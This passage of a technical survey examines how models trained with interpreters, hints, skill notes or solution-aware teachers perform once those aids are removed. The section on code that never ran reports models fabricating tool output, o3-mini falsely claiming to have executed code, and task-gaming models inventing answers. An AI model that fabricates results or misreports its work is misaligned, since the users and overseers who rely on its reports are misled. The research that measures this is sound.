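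Another approach is to combine an easy but unreliable check with a reliable one that takes more resources. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where the easy check gives each answer a score W equal to its true probability of being correct. Suppose using the reliable check carries a penalty of 1, and accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one carries a penalty of 5. Without the reliable check, the expected penalty is 5(1 − W) for accepting an answer and 5W for rejecting it. The best policy is to accept when W is above 0.8, reject when it is below 0.2, and use the reliable check in between. They prove that an optimal policy always has two thresholds of this kind. On mathematics and puzzle tasks, their method came close to the accuracy of checking everything while using far fewer reliable checks.

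The savings depend on how often the quick score is close to 0 or 1. If a scorer gives every guess in the worked example 0.2, its scores are right on average but don't help identify the correct guess.

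## Interpreters and other tools taken away

A verdict or a test result shows a model whether its answer is any good, while an interpreter returns the output of whatever program the model chooses to write. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model stops partway through a solution to write code. A sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) runs the code, and the output is added to the text the model reads before it continues.

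Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, give the example of counting necklaces of 16 red and blue beads with no three neighbouring beads of the same colour. Necklaces that match after a rotation or a flip count as one. Their trained 30-billion-parameter model recalled the standard formula, which averages the number of colourings that each of the 32 rotations and flips leaves unchanged. It wrote programs to count those colourings and got the correct answer, (2,272 + 544)/32 = 88. Before this training, the model worked in text and got 2,420/32 = 75.625, which cannot be a number of necklaces. It then ran one program, which repeated the wrong assumptions and rounded down, and answered 75.

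### Computing, exploring and checking

Lin and Xu (*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, 2025) and Cheng and colleagues classify the uses of code in similar ways. What a model loses without the interpreter depends on how it was using the interpreter.

In the simplest use of an interpreter, the model sets up the calculation and the interpreter does the arithmetic. Without the interpreter, the model can still do the arithmetic itself, but it needs more tokens and makes more mistakes.

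A model may also use code to explore, by working out small cases until a pattern appears or by searching many candidates. This use is much harder to replace. The first program in the necklace example goes through all 65,536 colourings of 16 beads. Writing these out at ten tokens per colouring would take about eight times the 81,920 tokens that Cheng and colleagues allowed for a whole answer. Lin and Xu argue that, for any token limit, some searches are too long to write out even though the program for them is short. Their argument assumes that the algorithm stays the same, but a model without an interpreter may find a shorter method. For the necklaces, a recurrence gives the same counts.

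A model that uses code to check a conjecture already has an answer, so removing the interpreter removes a chance to detect an error in it. The loss is smaller if the model would have ignored the result anyway. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of four tool-trained models on four sets of mathematics problems. For every model and problem set, at least 15% of the errors occurred when the tool returned the correct result but the model kept its own answer.

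### Lost capacity

Any model that makes good use of an interpreter will do worse without it on problems that need long calculations. This lost capacity produces a feedback gap, but only a comparison with a matched control trained without tools can show dependence. Neither the gap nor the dependence matters to users who will have the same interpreter.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a task that isolates lost capacity. A hidden rule combines a long list of terms, each of which depends on three of twelve bits. The model receives the first g terms and 32 examples, and has to identify the next term from 220 possibilities. It first has to cancel the effect of the known terms on each example. When g is 31, and about half of the known terms are active in any example, this takes roughly 500 small calculations. If each calculation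 had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 500 right would be 0.7%.

Without code execution, accuracy fell sharply as the list of known terms grew, even in much stronger models. With 127 known terms, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each found the next term in 3 of 100 trials without code execution. With code execution, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 50 trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 49 of 50.

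Koplow and colleagues then asked whether running the code helped, or just thinking in code and revising. They let two open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, use code to solve a step with 31 known terms. They kept the whole history in the prompt, including the successful program and its output, told each model that it could not run any more code, and gave it the examples for the next step. The model could revise its prediction up to three times. Accuracy was between 0% and 0.4% at every attempt, about the same as guessing, so having a working program to read did not help models that could not run it.

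The experiment cannot show dependence, because accuracy was at the level of guessing and could hardly fall further. A control that had never used an interpreter might have done just as badly.

### One model with its tools on and off

Cheng and colleagues come closer to measuring dependence. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on solutions written by a stronger model. One version learned only from solutions that used Python, and another from a mix of these and plain-text solutions. The table gives accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, and the share of text-only answers that reached the token limit unfinished. The gap is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

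| Version of the model | Tools on | Tools off | Feedback gap | Unfinished with tools off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 50.3 | 54.3 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Tool solutions only | 53.5 | 34.1 | 19.4 | 44 |
| Mixed solutions | 53.0 | 49.0 | 4.0 | 19 |

The absence of tools cannot explain the fall from 54.3% to 34.1%, because the model had no tools in either test. Fine-tuning damaged an ability that the model already had. Classifying the whole 20-point fall as withdrawal harm would require a control fine-tuned only on text solutions from the same teacher. That control might have declined too, as the 8B coding control of Gehring and colleagues did. The mixed version partly substitutes for this missing control. Including text solutions recovered 14.9 of the 20.2 points and reduced accuracy with tools by only half a point, so most of the damage probably came from leaving them out.

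The finished models show that a large gap between scores with and without tools can exist without such damage. After mixed fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning, presenting every problem both with and without tools. The final 4B model scored 71.3% on BeyondAIME with tools and 58.5% without, a gap of 12.8 points, but its unaided score was still 4.2 points above the starting model's. On AIME 2025 the unaided score fell from 82.5% to 79.2%, but this benchmark has only thirty questions.

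Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, once with an interpreter and once in text only, with the text-only model as a control. They wanted to find out what the interpreter adds, so they compared the control with the tool-trained model while its interpreter was on. This comparison does not measure the harm caused by taking the interpreter away.

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text and can use tools to enlarge part of an image or run Python. They prepared three sets of 2,000 worked solutions and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. In each set, 500 solutions used no tools. The other 1,500 each contained one tool call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. The three fine-tuned models then went through identical reinforcement learning, with tools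 available and a reward only for correct final answers. They tested each model on 6,431 questions about images, many of them charts or mathematical diagrams, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Calls per tool solution | Stage | Tools on (%) | Tools off (%) | Answers using a tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Fine-tuned | 59.3 | 59.7 | 67.7 |
| One | After reinforcement learning | 67.7 | 67.7 | 75.0 |
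| Two or three | Fine-tuned | 47.4 | 62.1 | 58.5 |
| Two or three | After reinforcement learning | 67.7 | 70.6 | 20.8 |
| Four or more | Fine-tuned | 43.5 | 63.5 | 50.6 |
| Four or more | After reinforcement learning | 66.2 | 68.9 | 5.4 |

Removing the tools made almost no difference to the one-call models and improved all the others, one of them by 20 points. The solutions with many calls averaged only 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the one-call set. Hu and colleagues suspect that models trained on the many-call solutions make badly planned calls.

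They also analyse when reinforcement learning keeps a tool habit. Let I be the share of answers that use a tool, C the accuracy of those answers and D the accuracy of the rest. In an idealised version of training,

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D),

so tool use spreads only while it succeeds more often than reasoning without tools. If half the answers use a tool and are right 40% of the time, and the other half are right 60% of the time, I falls at a rate of 0.05.

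The same assumptions imply that dD/dt = D(1 − D), whatever the value of I. In this idealised setting, frequent tool use doesn't slow learning to reason without tools. Real training uses a limited number of samples, so a model that nearly always calls a tool might get too little practice without them. The scores show no sign of this. During reinforcement learning, accuracy with tools off rose by 8.0 points for the one-call model, which used tools most, and by 5.4 points for the model that almost stopped using them. All six versions had trained with tools, so the study doesn't show how much a control trained without them would have gained.

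### When the instructions go with the tools

Most people use models with tools through a harness, a program that calls the model, runs its tools and returns the results. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from two harnesses, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, and left the rest of each harness unchanged. They tested two models on graduate-level science questions and on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, for four comparisons per harness. Accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons with ZeroClaw and rose in three of the four with OpenCode.

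Without tools, Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode answered correctly in 116 of 120 attempts at the AIME problems, up from 104 with tools. It solved 29 of the 30 problems in all four attempts and never solved the other one, whereas with tools it solved every problem at least once.

As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, this intervention changes both the prompt and the available tools. The prompt alone can affect accuracy substantially. When Cheng and colleagues offered a Python tool to the 30B Qwen3 reasoning model before any tool training, its accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 66% to 58%, although it made virtually no calls. Deleting the tool descriptions may therefore raise accuracy by removing a distraction, while losing the ability to run code lowers it. If removing the distraction added 8 points and losing code execution subtracted 3, accuracy would rise by 5 points even though running code was useful.

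An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the descriptions and making every call return an error. However, the model may then waste part of its token budget on failed calls.

### Output from code that never ran

A model whose tool doesn't respond can calculate by hand, say that it cannot do the task, or report output from a program that never ran. Cheng and colleagues give an example of invented output from the model fine-tuned only on solutions that used tools. The task was to find the smallest positive integer that is not a sum of 7,263 powers of two, each with a plus or minus sign. The model wrote a Python program to test sums of four terms. It had no sandbox to run the program in, so it made up the output. The invented output listed the numbers from 0 to 30 and stated that 31 was impossible.

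In fact, 31 = 16 + 8 + 8 − 1. The program also excluded 0 and printed only the ten largest numbers, so it could not have produced that list. The model still treated the result as evidence and did the same for five terms. It eventually repeated a nearly identical line more than 1,500 times, until it ran out of tokens. Cheng and colleagues think the model had learned the whole cycle of writing code, reading output and continuing, and kept it going without a sandbox. The recovery after mixed fine-tuning supports this explanation.

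The harness can also be partly responsible for fabricated tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports rates of fabrication from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. In 462 of the proprietary models' 469 runs without a tool call, the model had written both a tool request and a final answer in a single response. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before making the call, so the answer contained the result that the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B called its tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a different interface. These models are old, but the same mechanism could affect newer ones.

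Instructions also matter when a tool responds but returns nothing usable, and the question asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that a protective instruction works in these cases if it names something the model may do instead of answering. Removing the instruction that tells the model to rely on the tool's output does not explain the effect.

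Other proposed causes lie in training. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that o3-mini often claims to have completed such requests when it hasn't, and that its reasoning often reveals the deception. One of several possible explanations they suggest is deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies. A forum post, *Why do models task game*, reports that models that cheat more on agent tasks also tend to invent more answers about things that don't exist, such as a fake command-line tool. It offers this as weak evidence of a general tendency to make things up.

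OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a deception test for a related misuse of tools, in which a model uses a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI had found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The model does call the tool in such cases, so the test does not measure invented output.

Published rates are hard to compare because researchers classify hand calculation differently. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses requests that call for a tool the model doesn't have. It counts a direct answer as a hallucination, even if the answer is right, and counts admitting that the tool is missing as the correct response. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* looks at runs in which a separate calculation agent failed to return a number. It counts any final result that no tool produced as a major violation, and an intermediate step such as 1250 − 12.5 = 1237.5 as a minor one, although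 the arithmetic is right. Both measures can therefore penalise a model for honest arithmetic by hand, which may be what a user without a calculator wants.

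## Hints and skill notes in the prompt

Hints and skill notes describe how to approach a problem, so the model doesn't have to work out the approach itself. The model gets this help before it starts, whereas an interpreter helps while it is solving the problem. Trainers use hints and skill notes mostly on problems that the model almost never solves alone, so it gets little practice at solving those problems without them.

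### From an all-wrong group to a mixed one

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of finding the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, which equals 9(b + 7) − 56. So b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49, and their sum is 70. A model that expands the numerals wrongly may conclude that no base works. If all eight rollouts end that way, the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO.

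In self-hinting, the model being trained reads the reference solution and writes hints at three levels. For this problem, the weakest hint is to rewrite the numerals as ordinary expressions in b. The strongest gives b + 7 and 9b + 7 and suggests subtracting a multiple of one from the other. If a hint raises the chance of success from 1% to 30%, the chance that eight rollouts include both right and wrong answers rises from about 8% to 94%. A hint that raised success to 99% would be too strong, because the chance of getting both would fall back to about 8%.

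The update then makes the correct solutions more probable after the prompt that produced them, which is the question plus the hint. For a question q, a hint h and a sampled solution τ with advantage A, the update follows A ∇log π(τ|q + h). GRPO estimates the gradient of expected reward only if it updates the same distribution that it sampled from, which here is π(·|q + h). The trainer could delete the hint before computing the gradient, because users will send only q, but the update would then be closer to imitation, with the model copying solutions that were written with more information. An opening such as "we only need the divisors of 56" is reasonable after the strong hint, but without it the model would be guessing.

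An ablation supports keeping the hint in the update. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on very hard problems and tested without hints on six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 59.2% when the update included the hint and 56.5% when it did not. The model had scored 53.3% before training and reached only 54.1% after a shorter run with no hints, although that run sampled 32 rollouts per question.

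### Hint reliance and the transfer bound

A mixed group provides a learning signal for the hinted prompt, but that signal may not help the model answer the prompt without the hint. Xia and colleagues illustrate this with two hints for simplifying an expression. A model told to try factoring might have thought of that anyway and still has to find the factors, whereas a model given the finished factorisation only has to copy it.

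They measure this difference by hint reliance, which is how much more probable a solution is with the hint than without it, on a logarithmic scale:

ρ(τ; q, h) = log π(τ|q + h) − log π(τ|q).

The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reliance is also a sum over tokens. Suppose the hint "try factoring" raises the chance that the model starts to factor from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else. That adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the reliance. Now suppose the prompt contains the right factors, which the model nearly always copies but would write only once in 500 attempts without the hint. That adds about log 500, or 6.2.

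Let p_h be the chance of success with the hint and p the chance without it. Write P_h(τ|correct) and P(τ|correct) for the distributions over correct solutions in the two conditions. For any correct solution,

π(τ|q + h) = p_h P_h(τ|correct) and π(τ|q) = p P(τ|correct).

Taking logarithms, subtracting, and averaging over the correct solutions written with the hint gives the average reliance:

ρ_c = log(p_h/p) + KL(P_h(·|correct) ‖ P(·|correct)).

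The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is never negative. So ρ_c is at least log(p_h/p), and rearranging gives the transfer bound:

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ_c).

If the model succeeds half the time with the hint, a reliance of 1 means it succeeds at least 0.5/e of the time without it, or about 18%. With a reliance of 3, that lower bound falls to about 2.5%.

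The bound is only a minimum, so high reliance does not prove that a model needs the hint. Xia and colleagues found that introducing a hint with "Here is a hint to help you:" led the model to write phrases such as "Given the hint". Those words are improbable without a hint, so they raise the reliance even if the mathematics is the same. Xia and colleagues therefore add the hint to the question without an introduction.

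### Limits of the bound

Xia and colleagues divide each solution's reliance by its length in tokens, so that long solutions do not score worse just because of their length. The bound on unaided success does not hold for this per-token figure, although the figure can still be used to rank hints. For a 500-token solution with a total reliance of 10 and a hinted success rate of 50%, the bound guarantees an unaided success rate of only 0.002%. The estimator returns 10/500 = 0.02, and putting that into the formula would give 49%.

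The bound also describes only the current model and does not predict the effect of an update. An update that makes a solution more probable only on the hinted prompt, as in the earlier lookup table, raises the solution's reliance and leaves the unaided success rate unchanged. Low-reliance solutions plausibly transfer better, because the model already gives them some probability on the plain prompt, but this needs experimental support.

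A hint that helps a lot on a hard question cannot have low total reliance. If it raises success from 1% to 50%, the reliance is at least log 50, or 3.9. If the reliance is 1 and the hinted success rate is 50%, the model already succeeds in at least 18% of attempts without the hint. The chance that eight unaided attempts all fail is then at most 20%, so the trainer would seldom have needed the hint. For given success rates, a better hint can reduce only the divergence term, by leading the model to the kind of correct solution it would have written unaided.

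### Training a second model to write hints

Xia and colleagues use hint reliance in HiLL (Hint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), which trains a hint-writing model alongside the model that solves the problems. When all eight attempts at a question fail, the hint writer reads the question, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver then makes eight attempts with each hint. A valid hint with an observed success rate of p̂_h and a per-token reliance of ρ̂ scores

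R = [1 − p̂_h^8 − (1 − p̂_h)^8] · exp(−max(ρ̂, 0)/T), with T = 0.3.

The factor in brackets is the chance of a mixed group, and the exponential penalises reliance on the hint. The solver trains on the attempts made with the best hint, and the hint writer trains on the scores of all four hints.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on mathematics benchmarks and on two other benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, always without hints.

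| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Self-hinting | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

With GRPO as the control, HiLL's withdrawal harm on mathematics is −2.7 points for Llama and −3.1 for Qwen, so training with hints improved unaided performance. The reliance penalty accounts for 0.9 and 1.5 points of the improvement, respectively. Reliance climbed steadily during training without the penalty but stayed low with it. Lowering T, which strengthens the penalty, reduced reliance further but turned fewer all-wrong groups into mixed ones. On Llama, all three values of T that Xia and colleagues tried did better than no penalty.

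These gains are small, and the table gives only one score per setting, taken from the checkpoint with the best benchmark average. HiLL also uses more computation than GRPO, which may explain some of its advantage. Its training steps took 3.8 times as long for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen, because each question the model gets wrong on every attempt can require 32 more attempts. The test of the reliance penalty is better controlled, since the versions with and without it generate hints and sample in the same way.

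The penalty made hints shorter and less computational. In one problem, the solver had to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. HiLL's 18-word hint was to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter, and the solver succeeded in 13% of attempts. Without the penalty, the hint writer's 108-word hint set up coordinates and equations, and the solver succeeded in 38%. Under the scoring formula, the short hint scores higher than the long one only if the long one's reliance is at least about 0.12 per token higher.

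Another of HiLL's hints shows a weakness of the per-token measure. The problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is 25. The hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and "a result just above 25", which nearly gives the answer away. Xia and colleagues present it as an example of conceptual guidance. A leaked answer may change the probability of only a few tokens. If it raises the probability of one token from 1% to nearly 100%, it adds 4.6 to the total reliance, but less than 0.01 per token in a 500-token solution. The penalty then lowers the hint's score by only about 3%.

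### How much to reveal, and when

Researchers disagree about how much a hint should reveal and whether the training update should include it. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes HINT, which gives the model only one sentence of strategy. *ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the opening of a stronger model's solution.

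| Method | What the model receives | When it receives the hint | Prompt used in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLL | One to three sentences from a trained hint writer | After a group with no correct answer | Question and hint |
| Self-hinting | A hint of its own, at one of three levels | After a group with no correct answer, with stronger hints if failures continue | Question and hint |
| HINT | One sentence written in advance by a larger model | After a group with no correct answer | Question only |
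| ADHint | Up to 20% of a solution, or 40% in some experiments | In half the rollouts for each question | Question only, with the hint treated as part of the answer |

HiLL, self-hinting and HINT all give the model the question without a hint first. The model therefore practices unaided on any question it sometimes solves alone, and the hints stop once it no longer needs them. In self-hinting, the number of hinted questions per batch fell during training, which is direct evidence that the model's unaided performance improved.

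The level of help also has to change as the model improves. On the very hard problems, self-hinting reached 58.3% with newly written hints of medium strength, 55.4% with hints the model had written before training, and 56.5% with hints from GPT-5. The new hints beat GPT-5's only in runs of 400 steps, and after 200 steps the two scores were within 0.1 points of each other.

HINT computes its gradient on the plain question, as did the self-hinting ablation that lowered accuracy. To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues compare each token's probability under the policy being updated with its probability under the policy that wrote it, and shrink a group's update if the two differ greatly or inconsistently. For a hinted solution, the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second is roughly the negative of the token's hint reliance. HiLL uses hint reliance to choose hints, while HINT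 uses this similar quantity to weaken updates.

On Qwen2.5-7B, HINT averaged 42.9% on mathematics without hints at test time, compared with 42.1% for the same hints without the reweighting and 39.9% for both GRPO and BREAD, a method that reveals part of the solution. On the hardest level of a standard test set, HINT scored 66.4%, while GRPO and BREAD both scored 58.2%. Wang and colleagues also show a run with partial solutions in which the training reward rose quickly while test accuracy stayed flat.

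Their example of a successful hint is less convincing. The problem concerns positive integers a and b for which exactly 2,009 positive integers, including 1,776, cannot be written as ma + nb with m and n nonnegative. The hint is to ask how many integers cannot be written that way. The failed attempt had already used the formula for this number, (a − 1)(b − 1)/2, but wrongly chose a = 42 and b = 99, which share a factor of 3. The attempt with the hint checked for common factors and found 50 and 83, but the hint doesn't mention that check. A second attempt without the hint might have succeeded too.

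ADHint sets the length of a hint by the problem's difficulty. The model first makes eight unaided attempts. If two succeed, the failure rate is 75%, and the hint reveals about 15% of the solution, with some random variation. The model then makes eight attempts that continue from this opening. If six of these succeed, treating all sixteen attempts as one GRPO group gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. The advantages sum to −4 for the unaided attempts and +4 for the hinted attempts.

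Zhang and colleagues blame this imbalance for a training run in which reward kept rising with hints and collapsed without them. Their remedy gives more weight to correct answers when they are unaided and penalises failures more when they are hinted. In the example, the advantages become +2 for a correct unaided answer and −0.5 for an unaided failure, and about +0.67 and −1.5 for their hinted equivalents, so each set of attempts totals +1.

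The benchmark results do not match the collapse, which would otherwise be a clear case of a model losing the ability to work without hints. Zhang and colleagues also report an ablation that appears to use the same pooled group. In that ablation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, scored 57.7% without hints, compared with 56.5% for GRPO and 58.6% for the full method. Perhaps the 57.7% score came from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

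On the same model, GHPO and HintGRPO did much worse. Both can reveal larger parts of the solution on the hardest questions, and they scored 51.8% and 43.7% without hints, a withdrawal harm of 4.7 and 12.8 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods reveal too much, since training reward with hints exceeded 0.9. In their own method, raising the maximum share of the solution revealed from 20% to 60% lowered the score from 58.6% to 56.2%, slightly below GRPO.

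On text-only mathematics, however, both GHPO and HintGRPO beat GRPO by more than 3 points. The reference solutions for the image questions were also much longer, averaging 3,100 tokens, compared with a few hundred in earlier datasets. Some of the competing runs crashed, and Zhang and colleagues scored the last checkpoint before each crash. Part of the measured harm may therefore come from unstable training, which would make a model do worse even when given hints. Test scores with hints would help settle this, but the comparison includes only scores without them.

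### Skill notes taken away from an agent

Skill notes are more general than hints, since the same note can apply to many tasks. An agent doing household tasks might read "Heat the object before placing it in a receptacle", along with a description of when to apply it. SkillRL trains an agent with a library of such notes, updates the library during training, and lets the agent keep using it afterward.

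In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran SkillRL and tested the trained agents with and without their notes. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, as the mean and standard deviation of three training runs. The last two columns are in percentage points. The control is GRPO without notes.

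| Benchmark and model | SkillRL with notes | SkillRL without notes | GRPO | Feedback gap | Withdrawal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 71.9 ± 2.6 | 47.4 ± 9.4 | 67.9 ± 3.5 | 24.5 | 20.5 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 91.4 ± 2.1 | 84.8 ± 1.2 | 71.7 ± 3.0 | 6.7 | −13.1 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 29.1 ± 23.1 | 41.8 ± 13.1 | 52.8 ± 1.7 | −12.7 | 11.0 |
| WebShop, 7B | 72.1 ± 1.8 | 70.1 ± 5.3 | 57.6 ± 10.3 | 2.0 | −12.5 |

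The small model on ALFWorld fits the pattern of dependence. It scored slightly above the control when it had its notes and about 20 points below the control when it didn't. The runs without notes varied widely, but the 20-point difference is about twice the larger standard deviation. The 7B model also lost accuracy without its notes but remained well ahead of the control.

Most of the small model's drop in success came from two kinds of task. Without notes, its success rate fell from 86.4% to 16.0% on tasks that require cleaning an object and from 77.3% to 37.3% on those that require cooling one. On tasks that only require picking up an object and putting it somewhere, it fell from 86.7% to 79.0%. The 7B model's success rate fell most on cooling tasks, from 92.0% to 58.7%. The models may have relied on the notes for particular procedures and learned the rest themselves.

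On WebShop, the small model did better without its notes, but its scores with notes varied so much between runs that their average means little. The model scored below the control both with and without the notes, so their absence cannot be the only reason for its low score without them.

The comparison with GRPO is also flawed because SkillRL begins with supervised training on demonstrations and the GRPO control does not. Shi and colleagues provide a better control in two of the four cases, where they give a model similar supervised training and then run GRPO without notes. This control scored 73.6% with the small model on ALFWorld, which raises the withdrawal harm to 26.2 points. With the 7B model on WebShop it scored 73.7%, which changes the withdrawal harm from −12.5 to +3.6 points. SkillRL's apparent advantage in that case may therefore come from the demonstrations.

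SkillRL is meant to keep its notes, so these losses matter only to someone who wants to run the agent without them. One reason to do so is to use fewer tokens. With the small model on ALFWorld, a task used about 45,600 tokens with notes and 17,700 without. Shi and colleagues have a stake in the result because their own method, PATS, revises notes during training and discards them afterwards.

A smaller experiment suggests that training with notes may also help a model work without them. The 1.5B model was trained from one checkpoint with and without a fixed set of ten rules, using five random seeds. On 16 new ALFWorld tasks without the rules, the model trained with them succeeded 23.0% of the time and the control 17.7%, but the standard deviations were 6.4 and 7.9 points, both larger than the 5.3-point difference.

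They also measured the per-token form of hint reliance, which is how much the rules raised the log-probability per token, on 24 successful solutions. It fell by 38% after 50 training steps, as it should if the model was learning to act on the rules without reading them. However, the 24 solutions came from only two household scenarios, and 16 were for the same task.

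## Imitating a teacher that has seen the answer

If a model is trained with hints or skill notes in its prompt, its prompt will be different in use, when they are missing. Self-distillation avoids this difference because only the teacher's prompt contains the solution. If the student still learns to depend on the solution, that dependence must show in its reasoning.

### One training step

The student writes an answer y to a problem x. The teacher, a copy of the same model that also has the solution c, then scores every position in that answer. The loss is

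L(θ) = Σ_t KL(π_θ(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(·|x, c, y_<t)),

where y_<t is the answer before token t, π_θ is the student and π_T is the teacher, which the update leaves unchanged. KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all possible next tokens. Some versions swap P and Q, and some add a reward for correct answers.

Suppose the student has written a correct step, but its correctness isn't obvious from the problem alone. The student would continue with "Wait" 30% of the time and "So" 70% of the time. The teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, gives these words probabilities of 2% and 98%. This position adds 0.3 log(0.3/0.02) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.98), or about 0.58, to the loss, and the update makes "Wait" less probable. The student learns to skip a check that only the teacher can safely skip, as expected from the imitation gap.

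As with a privileged critic, the feedback gap is zero by construction, so finding harm requires a comparison with a control.

### Shorter answers with fewer second thoughts

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first measured how seeing a solution changes what a model writes. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, solved in one to four of eight attempts. Each full solution contained a long train of thought and a write-up of about 640 tokens. They counted occurrences in the model's output of ten words that often express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table shows that count divided by the output's length.

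| Added to the problem in the prompt | Correct (%) | Length (tokens) | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The write-up only | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Uncertainty words became rarer even relative to length, so shorter answers don't fully explain the drop. Kim and colleagues relate the pattern to how much each context c reduces uncertainty about the correct response y*, which they write as H(y*|x) − H(y*|x, c). The model uses fewer uncertainty words when the context reveals more about y*.

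They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in the prompt, and a control model on 800 correct ones written without it. Neither model had a solution in its prompt at test time. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last is in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Before training | Unguided responses | Solution-guided responses | Withdrawal harm |
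|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 | 30.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 | 27.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 | 30.6 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 | 25.4 |

Compared with a close control, the withdrawal harm is large on all four benchmarks. Every training response was correct, so filtering by the final answer didn't prevent it. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing uncertainty words, because the guided responses were also much shorter, averaging about 2,000 tokens compared with about 12,000 for the unguided ones. A model that learns to stop after 2,000 tokens may fail on hard problems whatever words it uses.

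### Scoring the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning on finished responses also causes exposure bias, since the student never practices continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy self-distillation, described above, removes that problem because the student writes the text it trains on. Kim and colleagues tested a version called SDPO, from Hübotter and colleagues (2026), on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with GRPO as the control.

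GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with the full solution lowered it by roughly 40%. The score fell less when the teacher's prompt contained only the write-up. Updating the teacher along with the student made the decline worse. Kim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher.

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long train of thought before the answer. With thinking on, SDPO lowered Qwen3-8B's score on competition problems below its starting point, while GRPO left it roughly stable. With thinking off, the model hedged little even before training, and its AIME 2024 score fell only from 25% to 23%.

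GRPO is an imperfect control because it differs from SDPO in more than the teacher's access to the solution. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) report a closer comparison in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained a student, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on, to match a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, on the student's own answers. When the teacher's prompt contained only the problem, the student's average on three competition benchmarks rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the prompt also contained the solution, the average fell to 35.0%, a withdrawal harm of 4.2 points relative to the problem-only teacher. When the teacher was a copy of the student from before training and had the solution, the average fell to 30.8%. All five thinking models they trained this way lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

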